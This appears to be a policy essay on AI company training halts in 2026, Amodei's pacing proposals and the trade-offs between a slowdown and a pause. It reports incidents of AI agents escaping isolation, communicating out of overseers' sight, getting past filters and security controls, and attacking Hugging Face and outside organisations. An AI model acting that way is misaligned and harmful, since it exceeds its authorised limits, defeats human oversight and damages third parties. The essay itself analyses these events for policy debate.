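All the slowdowns in the table below were voluntary decisions by companies, and several followed an accident. In the most serious accident, in July, OpenAI's test models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

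| Date | What the company stopped | Reason | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | Presumably its skill at hacking | Until June | Other Claude models |
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of danger | Not stated | Work that met the controls |
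| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack and the risks of Astra | Two weeks | Existing products |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Existing products |
| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Presumably break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks for the environments | Other training; a new model came out on 1 September |
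| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had got around security controls | No end date | Work on less capable models |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date | GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | Security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller experiments and product releases |
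| 30 November (reported) | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse needed first | Until detection improves | Models already on sale |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Anthropic described the suspension of its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

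OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the year, and accounts of its cause differ. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past an internet filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it has resumed.

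Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

No training halt with a known end date lasted close to the six months that the 2023 open letter called for. Most let a company fix a specific weakness and then resume training. This fits a slowdown in steps, but Barnett had expected governments to take those steps.

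### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of stronger models, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

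The later delays are compatible with this policy, since Anthropic seems to have been ahead at the time. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if it were behind, a situation the old pledge covered and the new policy exempts.

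### Amodei's call for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. One reason he gave was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

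He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so studying them for these dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he would spend the time on alignment, interpretability, better testing and "operational excellence". The last means fixing ordinary weaknesses in monitoring, data handling and the sealed environments where models train.

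His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

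The other leading developers responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators.

The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance.

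China also creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei has since said that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Democracies acting alone could gain about a year at most, which is the bottom of the range he wants. To gain two years, they would need a longer lead, or for China to slow down too. Amodei hopes that limits on chip exports will protect the lead, but Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to oppose them and has already persuaded the administration to relax one.

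### Five principles for a law

Anthropic at first supported laws that made companies disclose more about their models, such as those in California and New York. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outsiders, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. Under his proposal, an agency could block dangerous models, much as the aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. The rules would apply only to developers who had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

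On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a speed limit. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Authoritarian states must not get there first, he argues, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His outline for American legislation has five principles, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

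1. Companies would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A regulator could block a release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do in some banks.
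4. After training a significantly stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt.
5. The law would slow the frontier itself. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities, or it could block training and deployment above certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough. Amodei prefers the second option and would let an agency set the levels.

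States could still pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

Anthropic has begun applying a weaker version of the fourth principle to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. The company may lengthen this period over time. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

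The delay to pretraining was the larger step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. The company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

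### How much time a waiting period would gain

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the fourth principle with a model of accelerating AI research from the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

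A simplified version shows why. Suppose each new model makes research r times as fast as the one before, and the company must wait w days before using it. During those days, research runs at 1/r of the speed it could have reached, so each generation of models loses:

delay per generation = w × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.3 and w is 60, research loses about 14 days per generation, so it would take nine generations to lose roughly the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found. The wait slows research more when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when regulators would most want time to study the new one. If two successive models are nearly equal, the rule hardly slows research.

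In Gould and Bostock's results, the 60-day wait gains 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that ratio, Amodei's upper figure of 90 days would gain about six months, and gaining a full year would require a wait of nearly six months. Both estimates may be optimistic, because the ratio fell from 2.6 for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait and may keep falling as waits get longer.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the year or two he wants, but their calculation covers only the waiting period. The fifth principle could delay a model for much longer, because a developer that failed to show enough progress on safety would have to stay below the threshold. The length of that delay would depend on how strict the agency was, so nobody can estimate it from Amodei's outline.

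### Altman and Brockman's adjustable limit

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future*. They proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and the industry would raise that limit as safety methods improved. UA.News describes a ladder of capability levels in which a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of the next level before moving up. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control.

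To place models on this ladder, OpenAI suggests a measure called perplexity, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ for models. It captures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two pieces, its perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options each time.

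OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One cause is how a model divides text. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single piece and gets a perplexity of 16. The other splits it in two, gives each half a probability of 1/4, and gets a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. A regulator could correct for this by measuring every model's perplexity per word on the same secret text.

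A larger problem is that perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity also cannot show how far a model exceeds humans at planning or deception. It could help track progress, but it would be a poor legal limit by itself.

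Altman and Brockman did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that went over the limit. They did say the industry should agree on common rules, because a cautious company would otherwise lose to careless ones. Amodei's proposal is stronger on enforcement because a regulator could block a model even if its developer disagreed.

### Whether AI has slowed down

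By September, the halts had not slowed measured AI progress. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. The index was unlikely to show an effect yet, because the August halts came only weeks before Astra's release. Any effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay would appear in models released in 2027.

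METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the delay will have little effect. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and then worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still achieve what used to take 92 weeks. The actual loss should be smaller, since research at smaller scale continued.

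Amodei still calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors can use the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Releasing a finished model is different from starting to train a new one, so the comparison is less damaging than it first appears. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, while its pretraining was on hold. But Google has not announced a matching delay to its training, although Hassabis endorsed the first essay. If Google gains ground by January, Anthropic will face the choice its revised policy was written for.

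### Self-interest, antitrust and weak enforcement

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the Tech Trenches blogger asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when safety is good enough. It had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, as a business risk in the documents for its stock market listing. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei presented the same delay as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because lying in listing documents carries legal risk.

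Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence about motives because some funds had to buy the shares that day, as the stock was joining the indexes they follow. Evaluators inside the company could largely answer the question about the delay by checking when the run starts. They would also need to see the earlier plans to know whether it would otherwise have started in November.

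Other critics suspect "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. On the night of the first essay, the former White House adviser David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. After the second, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would have power over AI.

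The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would spare most small companies, which weakens Le Pogam's complaint, though a growing competitor would eventually have to comply. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts that this is regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private. AI companies are arguing in public, before voters who distrust them. They may still profit from a law they sincerely think is necessary, so Congress has to judge each rule by its effects.

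Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Each company may delay its own model, but an agreement among competitors to hold back better products could be illegal, even if the goal is safety. In 1969 the US government sued carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and he has suggested limited exemptions for work on safety. To meet Sacks's challenge legally, companies would have to slow down separately, and each would risk the others not following.

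Supporters of stricter limits doubt that the proposals would restrain anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, welcomes Amodei's principles but fears that companies could meet the formal requirements for a risk report while ignoring its purpose. He writes that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Casar considers the whole approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he answered the second essay by promoting the ban on superintelligence that he and Sanders want.

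### Which parts of the forecast have held

Barnett was right that people would pay attention. Schubert's reply about oil spills now looks much more plausible than Hobbhahn's story, in which the public shrugged when an AI hacked a cluster of chips. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced a bill within days of the disclosure, and OpenAI halted some of its training within weeks.

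Barnett was also right that the demands would grow stricter as models improved. Anthropic moved from disclosure to compulsory tests and then to a speed limit, and several states passed their own laws. His claim that this would happen without a special campaign is harder to judge. More than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter about pacing by the time OpenAI announced its first training pause, and campaigners had spent years preparing the arguments that politicians now use. But visible failures seem to have changed more minds than any campaign.

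Barnett's prediction about governments has mostly failed so far, at least in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Barnett expected governments to be sympathetic to many concerns about AI, but he did not allow enough for a president who mainly sees safety rules as a risk of losing the AI race.

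His estimate of 60% to 90% for rules on deception could still prove correct. The next president will take office in January 2029, almost six years before the deadline, and bills that require independent audits already have supporters in both parties. The lower half of the range seems more reasonable, because an audit law would not have to require the tests for deception he described.

People who expected society to react too late have a stronger case now than they did in 2023. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. If he is right, the important decisions may come before the next president takes office, while companies can still cancel their delays whenever they choose.

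## How a slowdown differs from a pause

Matthew Barnett predicts that society will slow AI step by step, while Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt. Both could be right, since someone may agree with Barnett about what governments will do and still think it won't prevent a catastrophe. The company delays of 2026 give Barnett's forecast some support, but they don't show whether slowing down is enough.

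In 2023, two supporters of milder measures also saw value in a global pause. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that a long, well-enforced global moratorium that also covered new chips could reduce the risk considerably, but that governments were unlikely to impose one without much clearer evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would have the whole world pause at once if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a pause that only some countries joined. Both therefore backed conditional commitments, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops if it finds one before its safeguards are ready.

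Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable without separating the two claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, better inspections might change his mind. Mowshowitz presumes he wouldn't, in which case Amodei's argument depends on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

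### How much delay each gives

Suppose developers work at a fraction s of full speed for T years. If a capability is still out of reach when the restriction ends, its arrival moves back by:

delay = T × (1 − s)

In a halt, s is zero, so two years of halt cause two years of delay, as do four years at half speed. The delays differ if a capability is close enough for developers to reach it during the slowdown. If it needs R years of work at full speed, the slowdown delays it by R × (1/s − 1) years. The table applies both formulas, assuming that companies normally produce a new generation of models every six months.

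| Measure | Delay to a capability one year away | Delay to a capability five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year halt | 2 years | 2 years |
| Four years at half speed | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three years with 60 days added to each generation | 4 months | 9 months |
| Three years with 90 days added to each generation | 6 months | 12 months |

The last two rows represent Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Adding 60 days to a six-month generation cuts the speed to about 75%, and adding 90 days cuts it to 67%. At those speeds, it would take 30 to 40 years to accumulate a ten-year delay, the threshold for an indefinite pause.

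These figures for the waiting period are upper bounds, because the wait restricts only some uses of a new model. The company could still sell the model, use it for safety work, and develop its successor with the help of the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a member of the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months and the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The same method gives a gain of two or three days from Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

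A slowdown also depends on what counts as full speed. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's research on well-specified tasks now goes about twice as fast as a year ago, so halving that speed would return the company to last year's pace. Amodei accepts this, writing that progress "will still seem fast", according to NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. A halt avoids this problem because development stops, however fast it could have gone.

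### What researchers learn in the meantime

If a new generation of AI models normally arrives every six months, four years at half speed would give researchers four new generations and a year to study each. A two-year pause would give them two years to study the models they already have.

*Pause For Thought* recounts that Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in 2023, argued that alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) needs advanced models to experiment on. She thought this was a strong reason to keep going. In her view, earlier theorists, who had no such models, were wrong and led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, objected that Bostrom's early work had got some things right and had anticipated something like the direction of current research. Scott Alexander concluded that Bostrom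 had made useful theoretical points but that most of his guesses about practice looked outdated.

Belrose was objecting to a pause that would have left researchers with GPT-4. In September, Amodei called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was arguing for a slowdown, but his remark also supports a short halt. If researchers still have so much to learn from existing models, they can do without new ones for a year or two.

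The Hugging Face attack supports both sides of this argument. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on thezvi, that OpenAI's models had shared what was in effect a message board for months of training, and that the company found out only after the attack. OpenAI could have discovered this without a newer model by looking harder at the ones it had. But researchers with only GPT-4 could hardly have studied hundreds of agents organising an attack, so new generations do reveal problems that older ones cannot. A halt of a year or two would probably reduce learning only slightly. Belrose's objection would be much stronger against a halt of several decades, because researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from the old models.

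### The jump when restrictions end

People often prefer a slowdown because it seems to avoid the sudden jump that a compute overhang can cause. Whether it avoids that jump depends on how the law slows developers down.

Suppose better chips and methods would normally let developers increase effective compute fourfold each year. If a law halts training for two years while chips and methods keep improving, developers could increase effective compute 16-fold (4 × 4) when the halt ends. Now suppose the law instead lets effective compute double each year for four years, which is half the normal speed on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute would grow 16-fold when it could have grown 256-fold, so lifting the law all at once would also allow a 16-fold jump. The slowdown still has an advantage, because people will have lived with several intermediate generations of AI by then.

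A waiting period builds up much less unused progress than a pause does. Developers keep using new chips and methods while the rule is in force, and when it ends, they can use one model a few weeks sooner than they otherwise could.

Supporters of a halt can answer that their proposed laws would restrict the buildup of research and chips. MIRI's draft treaty covers research and allows limits on chip production, and a government could raise the training limit gradually after the halt. A government that chose a slowdown to keep its AI industry growing would be unlikely to cap chip production.

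### How much cooperation each needs

The main practical advantage of a slowdown over a halt is that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has shown, and a country can do so for about as long as its lead lasts. This advantage disappears if the slowdown has to be long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he expects even a slowdown to require an international deal. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

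A country gains less by cheating on a slowdown than on a pause. If it secretly works at full speed, it takes six months to get six months ahead of countries that have paused, a year if they continue at half speed, and two years if they continue at 75% of full speed. A slowdown therefore gives inspectors more time to catch violations.

But violations of a waiting period are harder to recognise. Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly have to tell training from ordinary use, because any large training run is forbidden. A waiting period allows large runs, so inspectors must find out what a company's staff do with a finished model. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety work and that Anthropic decides what counts. Even an honest company can find the distinction difficult, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may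 also make it better at research.

Companies also have a strong financial reason not to slow down alone. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying that AI companies have only a few months after a release to recover their costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. If every company halted, no competitor could release a better model, so each could keep selling its best one for longer. Investors would still suffer because, as Ball notes, the data centres now under construction depend on a worldwide market.

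Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies with the biologists at Asilomar and with Boeing. The biologists restrained themselves in 1975 even though they were rivals. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to Boeing's position because they are competing for customers and investors. A slowdown that relies on voluntary restraint would probably weaken as soon as one of them fell behind.

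### How easily each can be undone

A government that finds a 90-day wait too burdensome can cut it to 30 days and will have lost only a few months. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) made a related case for rough rules that companies revise often. He feared that thorough research on AI risk could take decades, and thought companies should meanwhile treat their commitments like the first version of a software product, releasing them early and fixing faults as they appear. He suggested that critics should worry less about a policy's rigor and more about whether companies revise it and answer its open questions.

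Frequent revision can also weaken a rule, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February. A measure that is easy to correct is also easy to abandon, and supporters of a halt want one that a company cannot cancel when a competitor catches up.

Opponents of a halt worry that nobody will ever undo it. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. He put the chance that humanity without AI would be dead or in serious decline within a hundred years at more than 50%, most likely because of engineered diseases. By those estimates, a permanent pause would be a disaster. But he thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers, so he didn't conclude that governments should press on regardless.

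Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much that a pause on AI would never end. She thinks a society that stopped AI development would be very unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She compares the worriers to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also calls the harm from too much regulation minuscule next to the harm from too little.

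Grace's comparison is persuasive if the alternative is extinction, because a society can lift an unnecessary halt later, but nobody could undo the release of a superintelligence that escaped control. Her word "minuscule" is harder to accept, because some of the people who die during a halt might have lived if safe AI had come sooner. Her argument also favours any measure that prevents the disaster, so it supports a slowdown equally well if a slowdown would be enough to prevent it.

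### Danger at an unknown threshold

Nobody knows which generation of models will be the first that could cause a catastrophe. Sanders thinks this makes slowing down pointless. According to NDTV, he answered the companies' call for a slowdown in September by comparing them to a driver who speeds towards a cliff and eases off the accelerator instead of braking.

The comparison leaves out what a driver can do with extra time, such as finding out where the cliff is. A small calculation can include this. Suppose tests would miss a dangerous model half the time today, and safety research halves that chance every two years. If the dangerous generation arrives after t years, the chance that the tests miss it is:

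chance of missing it = 50% × 2^(−t/2)

| Where the danger lies | No restriction | Half speed for four years | Two-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| Fourth generation from now | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the danger is several model generations away, a pause and a slowdown do equally well. If the next generation is dangerous, the pause does better, because more of the safety research happens before anyone trains that model. This assumes that research goes equally fast in both cases. If researchers learn faster when they have new generations to study, as Belrose thought, the slowdown would do better against the more distant danger.

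Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that tests improve steadily, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions. If tests never get better at catching such a system, halving the speed of AI development or halting it for two years would only postpone the catastrophe, so they want a halt that lasts for decades.

The conditional pauses that Christiano and Karnofsky supported in 2023 depend on these tests even more, because a failed test triggers the halt. Alexander noted that people who wanted to time a pause precisely might not know when dangerous AI was close, and that supporters therefore advised being very conservative.

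The same difficulty affects Amodei's plan to block models above certain levels until safety improves. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work with Lifland, object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow everyone down without requiring officials to judge whether a particular model is safe. Developers could still approach the threshold, but they would do so later.

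### Whether a slowdown leads to a pause or replaces one

Some supporters see a slowdown as a chance to prepare. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) recommends using the time to build ways to detect secret development, independently assess dangerous abilities, and jointly monitor incidents. Voluntary pledges would come first, followed by binding rules and an international body to enforce them. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for could also support a later halt.

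Lifland would take the steps in the opposite order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The advantage of this order is that researchers would gain time before negotiations began. However, the president would have to agree, and Trump has rejected even a slowdown.

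Critics fear that company measures will replace law. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei's proposals may be an effort to head off regulation as pressure grows in Congress and among opponents of data centres. Westover and Sheffield warn that companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz already sees signs of this in how companies handle disclosure. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that it actually uses.

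There is some evidence that a slowdown can prepare for stricter rules. Amodei reports that independent evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic and that the White House Accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators who can check a 14-day wait could presumably also check whether a company had stopped training. Lifland sees value in Anthropic's short wait partly because it lets a company practise. In one earlier case, a lighter rule came before a halt. American officials reviewed risky virus experiments one by one from 2017, and Trump suspended funding for such work in 2025. It isn't clear that the reviews made the suspension easier.

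The slowdown has not visibly reduced the demand for a pause either. A day after the companies endorsed Amodei's first essay, Sanders called it "a start", said it was not enough, and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI. Casar used the second essay to promote their bill. If anything, company leaders' admissions have given campaigners something to quote. Holly Elmore, who led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, argued at the time that the pause movement should appeal directly to the public, because most people in Western countries already disliked AI. A company's small concession is less of a setback for campaigners who rely on voters instead of companies.

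The Accord gave an administration that had never wanted a pause a way to act on AI without limiting anyone's training, just as pressure for a law was growing. This is the clearest case so far in which a weaker measure seems to have displaced a stronger one, but Trump opposed limits before he signed the Accord, so he might well have done nothing without it.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its essays are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws. The draft would also have let the government block a dangerous model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock understands that people at Anthropic now call the bill a mistake, but he doesn't believe them. Amodei has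 promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a test of that promise, in which someone writes the strong federal bill the essay describes and asks Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
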